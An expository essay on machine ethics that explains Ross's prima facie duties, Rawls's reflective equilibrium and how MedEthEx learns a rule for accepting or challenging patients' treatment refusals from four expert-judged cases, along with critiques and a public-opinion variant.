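# Learning ethical principles for machines from expert-judged cases and demonstrations

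## Why teach a machine ethics by example

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make computers and robots choose ethically acceptable actions. A designer can write the ethical rules by hand, or the machine can learn them from examples, either situations that ethicists have judged or records of people behaving well.

Suppose a care robot brings an elderly woman her evening medicine and she refuses it. An hour later the robot reminds her, and she refuses again. Should it remind her once more, or notify her doctor? Nagging her intrudes on a decision that is hers to make, and reporting her intrudes further. But if the tablet is an antibiotic for a serious infection, doing nothing may seriously harm her, whereas a missed sleeping pill hardly matters. The answer depends on how much harm a missed dose can do and how soon, how much good the drug would have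 done, and whether she is refusing for reasons of her own or because she is confused or in pain.

### The trouble with a complete list

A designer who tried to settle all this in advance with a table would have to cover three grades of possible harm, three grades of lost benefit, twelve hourly checks between doses and four reasons for refusing. That makes 3 × 3 × 12 × 4 = 432 rows for one medicine and one patient. A computer can easily store them, but it is hard for a person to decide the right action for every row, and the table is no help in a situation it doesn't include.

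Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, argues that designers become unable to foresee every option as machines operate in more settings and respond to more of what matters morally in them, though he grants that they may well manage it for a simple system in a narrow setting. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, add that hundreds of people in separate teams build the parts of a large system, so possibly nobody understands how the whole will react to something new. Allen encountered a mild case of this after driving from Texas to California without using a certain credit card. When he tried to buy fuel with it almost 2,000 miles from home, the card company's computer treated the purchase as suspicious and flagged his account. A human employee removed the flag after hearing his explanation.

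They also point out that engineers lack a target to build towards. A good chess program wins games, but for moral behaviour, they write, "there's no clear task specification".

Listing cases in a table might still work for a robot that handles one pill in one ward. The argument against listing them is stronger for robots that do more than that.

### One theory or several duties

A general ethical theory would make the table unnecessary, because one formula would cover every row. The easiest theory to program is hedonistic act utilitarianism. Under this theory, the right action is the one likely to bring the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. Anderson, Anderson and Armen programmed it in a system called Jeremy, described in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006). For each person affected, the user estimates how much pleasure an action would bring, from 2 (very pleasurable)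 to −2 (very displeasurable), and how likely that is, which the program converts to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products and recommends the action with the highest total.

In the care robot's dilemma, suppose that notifying the doctor would very likely upset the woman badly (−2 × 0.8 = −1.6) and very likely please each of her grown-up children somewhat (1 × 0.8 = 0.8), while leaving her alone would change nobody's mood (0). If she has one child, notifying scores −0.8 and Jeremy recommends leaving her alone. If she has two, the options tie. If she has three, notifying scores +0.8 and Jeremy recommends contacting the doctor. The recommendation changes with the number of children, even though her illness and her reasons stay the same. A fuller estimate would include her future health, but enough children could still change the recommendation.

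Anderson and her co-authors, a team of one ethicist and two computer scientists, give a starker example, in which the theory can permit killing one person to save five. They say most ethicists reject the theory because it conflicts with intuition in this way.

Absolute rules do no better. A robot that must never interfere with a patient's decision will let a delirious woman go without her antibiotic if she refuses it, while a robot that must always prevent harm will keep pressing her to take it even when she is lucid.

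The philosopher W. D. Ross objected to both kinds of theory long before anyone thought of programming them. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) imagined a promise that would produce 1,000 units of good for one person if kept and 1,001 for someone else if broken. If producing good is the only duty, the promise should be broken, but Ross thought that almost nobody really believes this. He also rejected Immanuel Kant's view that promises bind without exception, because someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose may break the promise to help accident victims.

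Ross concluded that a person has several duties at once, none of them absolute. He called these prima facie duties, meaning that each one binds unless a weightier duty overrides it in the situation. He apologised for the phrase, which is Latin for "at first sight", because it could suggest that the duty is an illusion. An overridden duty still counts. A person who rightly breaks a promise should feel some compunction and make it up to the person they let down. Ross compared the duties to physical forces. Gravity pulls a body in a particular direction, but the body's actual path depends on every force acting on it.

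He proposed seven, without claiming that the list was complete:

- fidelity: keep promises, including the implicit promise to tell the truth
- reparation: make up for wrongs you have done
- gratitude: return the services that others have done you
- justice: prevent or upset a distribution of happiness that does not match what people deserve
- beneficence: make other people better off
- self-improvement: improve your own character and understanding
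- non-maleficence: do not injure others

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts only five basic duties, because Ross later included justice and self-improvement in a general duty to produce good. The two that matter most for the care robot are beneficence and non-maleficence. Respect for a patient's autonomy, which creates the dilemma, is not on the list. Anderson and colleagues explain that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress added it in their principles for medical ethics.

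### The gap Ross left

Ross offered only a few rough priorities that could guide the robot when its duties conflict. Not harming people is more binding than helping them, and promises, reparation and gratitude carry a good deal of weight. Beyond that, he wrote, "no general rules can, so far as I can see, be laid down". A person studies the situation as fully as possible and forms an opinion, which is never certain. Ross likened this to judging whether a poem is beautiful on the whole. One can list the poem's merits and faults, but cannot calculate the verdict from them.

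Anderson and colleagues regard this as a defect, since it lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing by declaring the convenient duty the weightiest. The political philosopher John Rawls similarly called a plurality of principles with no way to weigh them "half a conception" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Ross's defence was that his main opponents, who believed that several things are good in themselves, including knowledge and pleasure, had no formula for trading one against another either.

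Ross's remark is a fair reply to a rival philosopher, but it doesn't help a programmer, who cannot simply tell a robot to form a considered opinion. The remark also implies something like a prediction. If no general rule for weighing duties exists, a program that searches for one should find either nothing or a rule that fails on new cases. This prediction may be true of ethics in general but false of a small part of it, such as cases where patients refuse treatment.

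### Moving between cases and principles

Rawls had outlined a way to look for such rules twenty years before he made that complaint. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) tests principles against the verdicts of competent judges. He selects the judges for their intelligence, knowledge, open-mindedness and sympathy with the interests at stake. He ignores which principles they hold, because selecting judges by their principles would make the test circular. He then keeps only their considered judgments. These are verdicts where the judge has nothing to gain or fear from the decision, has looked into the facts, feels sure of the answer, and has not reached it by consciously applying an ethical principle. Other competent judges must also decide similar cases the same way.

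The next step is to find principles that reproduce these judgments. Any competent person who applies them to the same cases should reach the same verdicts as the judges. A set of principles fails if it gives no verdict on some case, or one that contradicts the judges. For Rawls, the principles should also settle new and difficult cases to the judges' satisfaction, and when a principle conflicts with a judgment, the judges should sometimes decide on reflection that the judgment was mistaken.

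Rawls later named this two-way movement reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version from a wide one. The narrow version fits principles to people's initial judgments with only minor corrections. In the wide version, people also weigh rival principles, arguments and background theories, and may revise any of their initial judgments.

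In 1951 Rawls thought it well known that "there are no mechanical methods of discovery" for ethical principles. In 2006 Anderson and colleagues used machine learning for the discovery step. They collect dilemmas in which duties conflict but ethicists agree on the right action, have the machine extract a general principle from them, then test the principle on further cases and refine it. Their medical advice program, MedEthEx, works this way.

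The team says its method essentially adopts Rawls's approach, which seems only half right. Their procedure resolves every conflict between the principle and the ethicists' verdicts by revising the principle. That is close to the narrow version of Rawls's approach, and it means that if all the judges share a mistake, the machine learns it. The team acknowledges a different limit, which is that the system can learn only as far as the experts agree.

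### Judged cases and demonstrations

A judged case consists of a situation, two or more possible actions, and a judge's verdict on which action is ethically preferable. For example, if a lucid patient has twice refused a painkiller and the care robot can either remind the patient again or notify the doctor, an ethicist might choose the reminder. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions taken in them by someone the designers trust to behave acceptably, such as a month's log of an experienced nurse's medicine rounds.

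Judged cases and logged demonstrations provide different information. A verdict identifies both the action the judge preferred and the one they rejected, but the judge sees only what the writer of the case chose to include. A log contains all the timing and detail of real work, but not the reasons for it. If a nurse never called the doctor on Sundays, the log doesn't show whether this was out of respect for the patients or because the doctor was away.

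Systems also differ in what they learn. Some learn a readable rule, such as "notify the doctor if the patient seems confused and a missed dose risks serious harm". Others learn a constraint, a limit the robot must respect while it pursues its task, such as no more than two reminders an evening. A related form is the reward function, which scores each step the robot takes, and the robot tries to maximise the total. Some systems learn temporal norms, explicit statements about what must or must not happen that can refer to earlier events, such as "after a second refusal, notify the doctor before the next dose is due". Others produce a verdict model, a neural network or language model trained to predict moral judgements. Given a description of the evening, it returns "acceptable" or "wrong", but it may contain no rule that a person could read.

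Researchers sort these methods by where the ethics comes from. In a top-down approach, the designers choose an ethical theory or a set of rules and program the machine to apply it, as with Jeremy. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns acceptable behaviour from data or rewards, with no theory to guide it. Researchers use the word "hybrid" in different ways. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) reports that Wallach, Allen and Smit use it for a machine that starts with a set of rules or values and modifies them. The paper itself uses it for a machine that combines symbolic methods, such as reasoning from rules, with methods such as learning from labelled examples. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) use it for a machine that learns some of the information an ethical theory needs, such as how good or bad each outcome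 is, and then applies the theory from the top down.

Dennis and Fisher's usage fits the idea of learning to balance Ross's duties rather well. Philosophers supply the duties, and the program learns from examples how to weigh them, which Ross left unspecified. Charisi and colleagues classify the Andersons' later work of this kind as bottom-up because it uses machine learning, but a program that receives its list of duties from ethicists is not purely bottom-up.

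### Inspection, verification and validation

People who would rely on a learned rule can check it in several ways, and a rule can pass one check but fail another. Inspection means reading the rule to see what it requires. Verification, as Dennis and Fisher define it, means "establishing that the system under construction conforms to the specified requirements", as when a builder measures a finished doorway against the architect's drawing. Validation means checking whether the requirements were right in the first place. A doorway that matches the drawing exactly would fail validation if it were too narrow for the new owner's wheelchair.

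Hand-written ethics needs all of these checks too, as Dennis and Fisher show with a smart-home program that follows the doctrine of double effect. Among other things, this principle from Catholic theology forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one, even when the good outweighs the bad. In their example, a fire breaks out at night. Having the lights on scores −1 for the electricity used, and having the people safe scores +10, for a total of +9. But the people need the lights to see their way out, so the small bad effect is a means to the good one. The doctrine forbids this, so the program does not evacuate the house.

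The model is only about a dozen lines long, but its developers still missed the problem. Checking the program against the doctrine would not have revealed the problem, because the program obeyed the doctrine. It failed a different requirement, that the house should always evacuate in a fire. Even after finding the problem, the developers could not agree how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on, which would stop it counting as a means of escape.

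People had written that rule themselves, in symbols they had chosen. When a machine extracts a rule from a few judged cases or a month of nursing logs, people may not be able to read it or verify it against a requirement such as "never ignore a life-threatening refusal". It is also unclear whether the rule still gives the right answer for a patient, a medicine or a reason for refusing that none of the examples included, although the prospect of handling such new cases is what made examples attractive in the first place.

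## Turning a moral case into numbers, and choosing who judges it

Before a program can search for a rule behind ethicists' verdicts, someone has to turn each case into a row of whole numbers and decide whose verdicts count as correct. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Anderson, a philosopher, built MedEthEx with Chris Armen and published both steps in enough detail to check by hand.

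### Features, duties and cases

The terms come from *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), which describes a program that helps ethicists work out a principle by asking them about example cases. A feature is anything about an action that matters ethically, such as harm, benefit or respect for autonomy. An integer records how far the feature is present (positive) or absent (negative) in an action. Each feature comes with a duty to maximise or minimise it, and another integer records how far the action satisfies (positive) or violates (negative) that duty. The two integers are the same for a duty to maximise, but the sign flips for a duty to minimise, so an action with a harm of 2 scores −2 on the duty to minimise harm.

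The program then represents an action as a tuple, an ordered list of its duty scores. It treats two actions with the same scores as ethically identical, even if they differ in other ways.

A case compares two actions. For each duty, the duty differential is the preferred action's score minus the rejected action's score. It is positive when the duty favours the preferred action and negative when it favours the rejected one. Swapping the two actions flips every sign and gives the negative case, which the program must learn to reject, so each verdict yields two training examples.

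MedEthEx deals with a single type of dilemma. A health worker has recommended a treatment, a competent adult patient has refused it, and the worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the choice, and Anderson and colleagues gave each score a fixed meaning:

| Score | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
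| +2 | likely to prevent severe harm | likely to improve quality of life significantly | follows the patient's wishes, believing the decision fully autonomous |
| +1 | likely to prevent some harm | likely to improve quality of life somewhat | follows the patient's wishes, believing the decision less than fully autonomous |
| 0 | unlikely to cause or prevent harm | neither action likely to improve quality of life | – |
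| −1 | likely to cause some preventable harm | the other action would likely have improved quality of life somewhat | tries again to change the patient's mind |
| −2 | likely to cause severe preventable harm | the other action would likely have improved quality of life significantly | – |

The scale for respect for autonomy omits 0, because the patient's autonomy is always at stake, and −2, because nobody forces treatment on the patient. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and the likely consequences of refusing, faces no outside pressure such as a lack of money, and is free of internal constraints such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fear.

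Suppose a man refuses an antibiotic because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid him to take medicine. The antibiotic would almost certainly cure his infection, which will probably kill him otherwise.

| | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept minus try again | −4 | −4 | +3 |

The verdict is to accept, because a competent adult should control what happens to his own body. The case is therefore (−4, −4, 3), and its negative is (4, 4, −3). Two duties favour trying again as strongly as the scale allows, but autonomy outweighs them both. The numbers alone don't show that a 3 should outweigh two 4s, so the program has to learn this from the verdicts.

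### What the numbers already assume

Filling in this table already required some moral judgement. Trying again scores +2 for non-maleficence, which on the published scale means that it will likely prevent severe harm. That score is right only if another attempt at persuasion is likely to work, but a man with lifelong religious objections will probably refuse again. If death is likely whatever the worker does, both actions should arguably score the same on harm and benefit, and the case becomes (0, 0, 3). The verdict stays the same, but harm and benefit no longer count against it.

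The scale also takes into account how autonomous a refusal is. Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy, while accepting the refusal scores +2 if it is fully autonomous and +1 otherwise, so the differential is 3 or 2. The differential for a lucid believer's refusal is therefore just one point higher than for a delirious person's, and refusals based on a false rumour get the same score as those caused by depression.

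This compression makes the problem small. Three grades of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases, while a table for the care robot needed 432 rows. Anderson and colleagues also combine the intensity of an effect, its duration and the number of people affected into one score for each duty.

A nurse who wants advice from MedEthEx doesn't have to know any of this. The program has a small question-and-answer routine for each duty, built as a finite-state automaton, a diagram of states in which each answer determines the next state. The starting and intermediate states are questions, and the final states are scores or requests for more information. For autonomy, a routine might ask whether the patient understands what will happen without the drug. A "no" would lead straight to a score of +1 for accepting, and a "yes" to a question about outside pressure.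 Once every routine has finished, the program has a complete set of scores for both actions. Ethicists supplied the knowledge behind the questions, so their views affect how a case is scored before any verdict is reached.

A dispute over the care robot's dilemma shows how much a single score can affect the decision. A patient refuses a medicine that would only make her more comfortable, and the Andersons hold that the system should not notify the overseer. To represent their reasoning, Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, score notifying as (0, 1, −2) and not notifying as (0, −1, 2). The differentials for not notifying are then (0, −2, 4), and the 4 for autonomy determines the decision.

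Hooker and Kim reject the −2. In their view, someone violates a patient's autonomy only by interfering with something she plans to do, and a phone call to a supervisor doesn't interfere with her plans, even if she would prefer that nobody made it. If both actions get the same autonomy score, the differentials become (0, −2, 0). The facts of the case are the same, but no duty now favours staying silent.

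Another of their objections is weaker. They imagine a company that gets an innocent manager jailed to raise its share price, and argue that the violation of her autonomy would have to score −10,001 to outweigh a benefit of 10,000 to the shareholders, but only −2 if there were one shareholder. That would follow if the Andersons' programs added up the scores, as Jeremy did, but their principles set a separate minimum for each duty differential, so a rule can protect autonomy however large the benefit. The example does raise a difficult question about what a score of 2 should mean when an action may affect one person or ten thousand.

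### The case for asking ethicists

The Andersons want ethicists to set the scores as well as give the verdicts. In a 2011 passage that Hooker and Kim quote, the Andersons appeal to "an expertise that comes from thinking long and deeply about ethical matters" and doubt that ordinary people are the best judges of dilemmas.

Anderson and Anderson also think ethicists agree more than outsiders suppose. In many particular dilemmas, they write, ethicists share a view of which features matter and what the right action is. They expect such agreement in many of the areas where autonomous machines are likely to work, because people agree more easily on how machines should treat humans than on how humans should treat each other. They think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists really disagree. When ethicists do disagree, the numbers help to show whether they listed different features,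 scored the same feature differently, or weighed the same scores differently.

MedEthEx took its correct answers from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the team's own ethicist, so they rested on the judgment of only three people. Anderson and colleagues say their ethicist's views reflect a general consensus. The team chose medicine partly because it believed biomedical ethicists agree more than other applied ethicists do, which is plausible, but the article cites no survey of them.

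Keeping machines out of disputed decisions is also difficult because, as Hooker and Kim point out, not choosing is itself a choice. An advice program can return a hard case to the nurse. But when a robot is alone with a patient at night and cannot determine whether to notify the doctor, any delay is in effect a decision not to.

### Can a verdict justify a rule?

The deeper objection is that an ethicist's intuition is a fact about what the ethicist thinks, and no moral conclusion follows from that fact alone. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) starts from a rule of logic that goes back to David Hume. A normative conclusion, meaning one that guides action or calls something right or wrong, can't follow from premises alone unless at least one of them is normative too. It doesn't follow from "few people tell the truth" that lying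 is ethical, or from "these ethicists think his refusal should stand" that it should.

Kim and colleagues object to adding the premise that machines ought to have our values, on the grounds that most people cheat a little and that people don't want to adopt all the values they observe in others.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, are fairly kind to the Andersons, who at least rely on thoughtful people and not on everyone. They suggest two ways to read the Andersons' method. The first is that ethicists' intuitions may just tend to match valid ethical principles. But checking this would require already knowing those principles, and anyone who knew them could give them to the machine directly. The second is that Ross may have been right that careful people can perceive rightness itself, roughly as they perceive a truth of logic. In that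 case nobody is deriving an "ought" from natural facts, but the property they perceive is mysterious, and it is hard to see what a designer should do when careful people disagree.

Hooker and Kim also doubt that ethicists are better judges than anyone else. Their early evidence was poor. They concede in a footnote that the review they cite compared ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and did not directly study their intuitions. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) cite several studies that are more relevant, and conclude that ethicists' judgements are as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as those of lay people. They argue that learning cannot repair this, because designers need independent principles to tell good training data from bad, and extracting those principles from the same data would be circular.

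The Andersons' method can be defended using Rawls's reflective equilibrium. On this view, the argument starts from the ethicist's claim that accepting the refusal is right. That claim is already normative, so the logical rule doesn't block the inference. Kim and colleagues themselves make this distinction when they class "lying is unethical" as normative and "many people find deception to be unethical" as descriptive.

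The claim still needs support, which in reflective equilibrium comes from how well it fits with other judgements and principles, any of which may need to be revised. The Andersons' version is weak here because it normally doesn't revise the verdicts. GenEth flags two cases that have identical scores but opposite verdicts, which gives an ethicist a chance to reconsider, but it usually resolves the conflict by adding a feature or widening a scale.

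*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the objection against every method that learns values from data. It considers the defence that designers can assume an ethical framework and use data only to estimate its parameters, which describes MedEthEx well. It replies that this "relocates the is-ought gap rather than crossing it".

That seems correct, but it is less damaging than it sounds, because people can now argue about the assumption that these three duties are the ones that matter when a patient refuses treatment and that these judges weigh them well. Kim and colleagues need a starting point too. They derive their principles from the consistency of an agent's reasons. For example, someone who steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it can't rationally believe that he would still get away with it if everyone with those reasons did the same, because the shop would tighten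 its security. They use observation only to settle factual matters, such as how shopkeepers would react. They state explicitly in their 2021 paper that they are not trying to convince readers that this tradition in ethics is superior to others. Doubt about the starting point is therefore as much a problem for hand-written ethics as for learned ethics.

### Asking the public

By 2020 the Andersons had moved some way towards consulting ordinary people. *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion to guide public policy* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) begins with a German committee that drafted guidelines for automated vehicles. The committee was firm about uncontroversial matters, such as a ban on distinguishing between victims by age or gender, but vague about harder trade-offs. It said that a car should have no general rule to save its driver unconditionally, but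 that the driver's wellbeing could not come last either.

Awad and colleagues propose letting the public settle such trade-offs. Experts choose the conflicting features and write short scenarios that combine them, and members of the public choose an action in each. Inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that outputs logical rules, then extracts a principle from these choices. The principle serves both as a rule for the machine and as a policy that people can read.

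They tried this on 16 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car should spare. About 1,200 people gave roughly 15,500 answers, and the majority's choice became the verdict in each dilemma. In one dilemma, the car can continue and kill two men crossing legally, or swerve and kill one woman crossing illegally. The duties are to spare as many persons, females, adults, law-abiding people, males and young people as possible. In that order, continuing scores (1, 1, 1, −1, −2, 0) and swerving scores (2, −1, 2, 2, 2, 0). The majority chose to swerve, so the differentials are (1, −2, 1, 3, 4, 0).

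In all 16 dilemmas, the majority spared whoever was crossing legally, even when that meant saving one person instead of two. The preferred action always scores exactly 3 more on legality, so a single condition on legality would reproduce every verdict. The published rule also sets minimums for the women, men and young people spared, though these are unnecessary. Gender could enter the rule only because someone had included it in the list of duties.

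To find a more readable policy, the team used another procedure, which starts with a rule that accepts nothing and loosens it just enough to accept every preferred action. For four dilemmas, their worked table mistakenly uses the verdicts of "spare legal adults and most children", a policy the researchers had invented as a test, instead of the public's verdicts. The resulting minimums are (−1, −4, −1, −3, −4, 0). The negative of the case above, (−1, 2, −1, −3, −4, 0), meets all of them, so the rule accepts killing the two law-abiding men as well as sparing them. With the majority's real verdicts, the procedure gives a minimum of 3 for legality, which is the policy the public had followed.

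Even with the right verdicts in the table, a majority can be wrong. Kim and colleagues recall that Pennsylvania's constitutional convention voted 77 to 45 in 1838 to deny black men the vote. Awad and colleagues also worry about mistaken majorities, and about biased or poorly informed answers. They would prefer a nationally representative sample to their own respondents, who were mostly male and college-educated, in their twenties or thirties. They suggest using public opinion as a tie-breaker when experts cannot agree, with experts overseeing the process. This is hard to reconcile with the Andersons' earlier view that machines should not decide such cases at all. The main reasons offered for using public opinion are democratic values, public acceptance and a sense of involvement, which may make a decision legitimate but don't make it right.

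The public also answers only the questions that experts put to it. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of features is debatable and often biased, and suggest that citizens could help choose them. Leaving a feature out is a moral decision too. The Moral Machine's scenarios don't mention race, and Kim and colleagues point out that a model built on them therefore hides any racial prejudice its respondents have while keeping their other preferences unexamined. Nobody asked the 1,200 respondents how to count deaths, either. The scores subtract deaths under "males" and "females" but not under "persons". Subtracting them under "persons" too would raise the advantage of swerving on that duty from 1 to 2.

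## Learning to balance three duties from four medical cases

The program MedEthEx learned from verdicts on four patients' cases when a health worker should accept a refusal of treatment and when to try again. Its rule is short enough to work through by hand. *MedEthEx* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) presents the program as a prototype and a first step towards machines that can deal with patients in an ethically sensitive way.

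Harm has three grades, lost benefit has three and autonomy has two, so only 18 cases are possible. When accepting the patient's refusal is right, the differentials for non-maleficence and beneficence are each 0, −2 or −4, and the differential for autonomy is 3 if the refusal is fully autonomous and 2 otherwise. When trying again is right, the signs are reversed.

### The four patients

One patient is the man whose religion forbids the antibiotic that would probably save his life. The worker should accept his refusal.

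Another patient has a virus that must run its course. A medicine could ease some of his symptoms, but he refuses it because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. This misinformation makes his refusal less than fully autonomous. The doctor should still accept it, since the medicine would do too little good to justify pressing him.

A man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain, because he has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he has no cancer. The doctor should try again to persuade him, because without treatment the patient will die sooner and might later wish he had had the extra time.

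The last patient has a very large noncancerous growth on his face. It has damaged his career and social life, and after repeated rejection he has resigned himself to being an outcast. He refuses simple, safe surgery, and his doctor is convinced that the refusal comes from depression caused by the growth. The doctor should try again to persuade him, because surgery could vastly improve the patient's life.

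Anderson and colleagues score the four cases as follows:

| Treatment refused | Right action | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| Symptom relief | accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Chemotherapy | try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Surgery | try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

Some of these scores are debatable. For example, the team scored leaving the growth in place as a lost benefit but not as a harm, although the growth is ruining the man's life. If they had scored it as a harm too, no training case would have shown that lost benefit alone can justify a second attempt.

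### Searching for a rule

MedEthEx finds its rule by inductive logic programming. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) introduces the method with an example of four people, of whom only Alice is happy. Alice builds Lego and enjoys it. Bob builds Lego but doesn't enjoy it, Claire enjoys it but works as an estate agent, and Dave is an estate agent who doesn't enjoy it. From these facts, a program can induce the rule that anyone who builds Lego and enjoys it is happy.

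The examples can also be comparisons. In a 1992 drug-design project that Cropper and Dumančić describe, a positive example was a pair of drugs with the more active one first, and a negative example was a pair with the less active one first. The program learned which chemical properties make one drug more active than another. MedEthEx compares actions instead of drugs. It learns the relation supersedes(Action1, Action2), which is true when Action1 is ethically preferable to Action2. The four verdicts and their negatives provide eight examples.

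The program looks for a rule that is complete, meaning it covers every positive example, and consistent, meaning it covers no negative example. Phua (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*, still uses these definitions but with a very different learner, a neural network that trains on random logical formulas and can then produce rules for new data without retraining. As in MedEthEx, each of Phua's rules is a set of clauses joined by "or", and each clause is a set of conditions joined by "and".

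In MedEthEx, a clause sets a minimum for each of the three duty differentials. The search starts with a single clause whose minimums are all −4, the lowest possible value, so it covers every example, including the negative ones. The program then raises the minimums until the clause no longer covers any negative example.

Raising a minimum can only remove cases from a clause. As Cropper and Dumančić explain, making a clause stricter can never bring back a positive example it has lost. The program has to add another clause to cover that example, which works because the rule holds if any one of its clauses holds.

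The team's journal article gives the finished clauses but not the steps that led to them. Working through the procedure by hand, one patient at a time, produces exactly the published clauses:

1. The antibiotic case has the negative (4, 4, −3). Since 4 is the highest possible differential, no minimum for non-maleficence or beneficence can exclude it. The autonomy minimum has to rise to −2.
2. The symptom-relief case has the negative (0, 2, −2). An autonomy minimum of −1 excludes it and still covers both patients so far.
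3. The chemotherapy case has the negative (−2, −2, 2), which the clause covers. An autonomy minimum of 3 would exclude it but lose the symptom-relief patient. A non-maleficence minimum of −1 would exclude it but lose the antibiotic patient, and a beneficence minimum of −1 would lose both. The program therefore needs one clause for the antibiotic patient (autonomy at least 3) and another for the symptom-relief patient (non-maleficence at least −1 and autonomy at least −1). Neither covers the chemotherapy patient, so it adds a clause for him: non-maleficence at least 1 and autonomy at least −2.
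4. The surgery case has the negative (0, −4, 2), which meets the symptom-relief patient's clause. Adding a beneficence minimum of −3 to that clause excludes it. The surgery patient himself still needs a clause, which is beneficence at least 3 and autonomy at least −2.

### The rule in plain words

The finished rule has four clauses. A dash means that the minimum is still −4 and so has no effect.

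| Non-maleficence at least | Beneficence at least | Autonomy at least | Meaning in this dilemma | Newly covered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 3 | Accept any fully autonomous refusal | 9 |
| −1 | −3 | −1 | Accept a refusal that risks no harm and costs at most some quality of life | 2 |
| 1 | – | −2 | Try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and risks any harm | 6 |
| – | 3 | −2 | Try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and costs a lot of quality of life | 1 |

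The odd-looking minimums make sense given which differentials can occur. Those for non-maleficence and beneficence are always even, so "at least −1" means the same as "at least 0", and "at least −3" the same as "at least −2". The autonomy differential is always −3, −2, 2 or 3, so a minimum of −2 rules out only −3, which stands for pressing a patient whose refusal is fully autonomous.

The last column counts each case once, under the first clause that covers it. The clause for refusals with little at stake covers four cases in total, including two fully autonomous refusals. The clause for lost quality of life covers three in total, including two that also involve harm.

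All nine fully autonomous refusals get the answer "accept". The other nine divide like this:

| Refusal not fully autonomous | No lost benefit | Some lost benefit | Large lost benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | accept | accept (symptom relief) | try again (surgery) |
| Some harm | try again | try again (chemotherapy) | try again |
| Severe harm | try again | try again | try again |

Suppose a delirious woman refuses an antibiotic for a life-threatening infection that would also leave her much weaker. Accepting her refusal scores (−2, −2, 1) and trying again scores (2, 2, −1). MedEthEx subtracts each action's scores from the other's. Trying again minus accepting is (4, 4, −2), which meets the clause about harm. Accepting minus trying again is (−4, −4, 2), which meets no clause because autonomy is below 3, non-maleficence is below −1, and beneficence is below 3. The program therefore advises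 the nurse to try again. It performs this check with resolution, a standard method of automatic theorem proving.

The same comparison works for all 18 cases, since at least one clause covers the preferred action and none covers the rejected one. But differentials between −4 and 4 allow 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 triples, and the clauses' results on the 693 that never arise in this dilemma need a separate check.

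The team also used the rule in EthEl, a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine. According to Tolmeijer and colleagues (2020) in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a human overseer tells EthEl when a dose is due, how much harm missing it could do and how many hours that harm would take to develop. EthEl applies the rule to decide when a refusal is serious enough to contact the overseer, and treats that contact as equivalent to trying again to persuade the patient. But none of the four verdicts was about reporting a patient to someone else, which may well be more intrusive than another attempt at persuasion.

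### How much the verdicts settled

Anderson and Anderson report in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009) that the rule gives the correct answer in all 14 cases the program never saw. They believe nobody had stated the rule explicitly before, and offer it as evidence that machine learning can discover new ethical principles.

Of the 14 correct answers, 12 follow from the training verdicts by common sense, which makes the result less impressive. If a worker should respect a fully autonomous refusal even when it means death and the greatest loss of benefit, as in the antibiotic case, then the worker should also respect one that does less damage. That settles eight more cases. The symptom-relief verdict settles the case where the patient loses nothing by refusing. The chemotherapy verdict settles three cases where the harm and the lost benefit from refusing are both at least as great as in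 the chemotherapy case, and one of the two is greater.

That leaves two real predictions. In both, the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous and risks harm (some in one case, severe in the other) but would not reduce the patient's quality of life. No training patient was in this position. The program covers these cases because it left beneficence out of the clause about harm, as it searches for clauses that set as few minimums as possible. A clause that also required a beneficence differential of at least 1 would have fitted the eight examples equally well, but the rule would then have given no answer in either case.

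Anderson and colleagues write that the learned rule supports Ross's insight that harming people is worse than failing to help them. Under the rule, any harm justifies another attempt, but a small loss of benefit does not. The four training verdicts don't show this difference, however, because the chemotherapy patient risked both some harm and some lost benefit. A rule that treats harm and lost benefit exactly alike also agrees with all four verdicts. It grades each from 0 to 2 and calls for another attempt whenever a refusal is not fully autonomous and the grades total at least 2. Its prediction differs from the learned rule's in only one of the 18 cases, where a refusal risks some harm but no loss of benefit.

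The evidence for Ross's ranking is therefore the ethicists' answer in that one case, which the program predicted without having learned it from a verdict. The ranking also differs slightly from the one Ross had in mind. His duty was not to injure others, but a doctor who accepts a patient's refusal only allows harm. The 2009 article covers both by treating causing or allowing harm as worse than failing to help.

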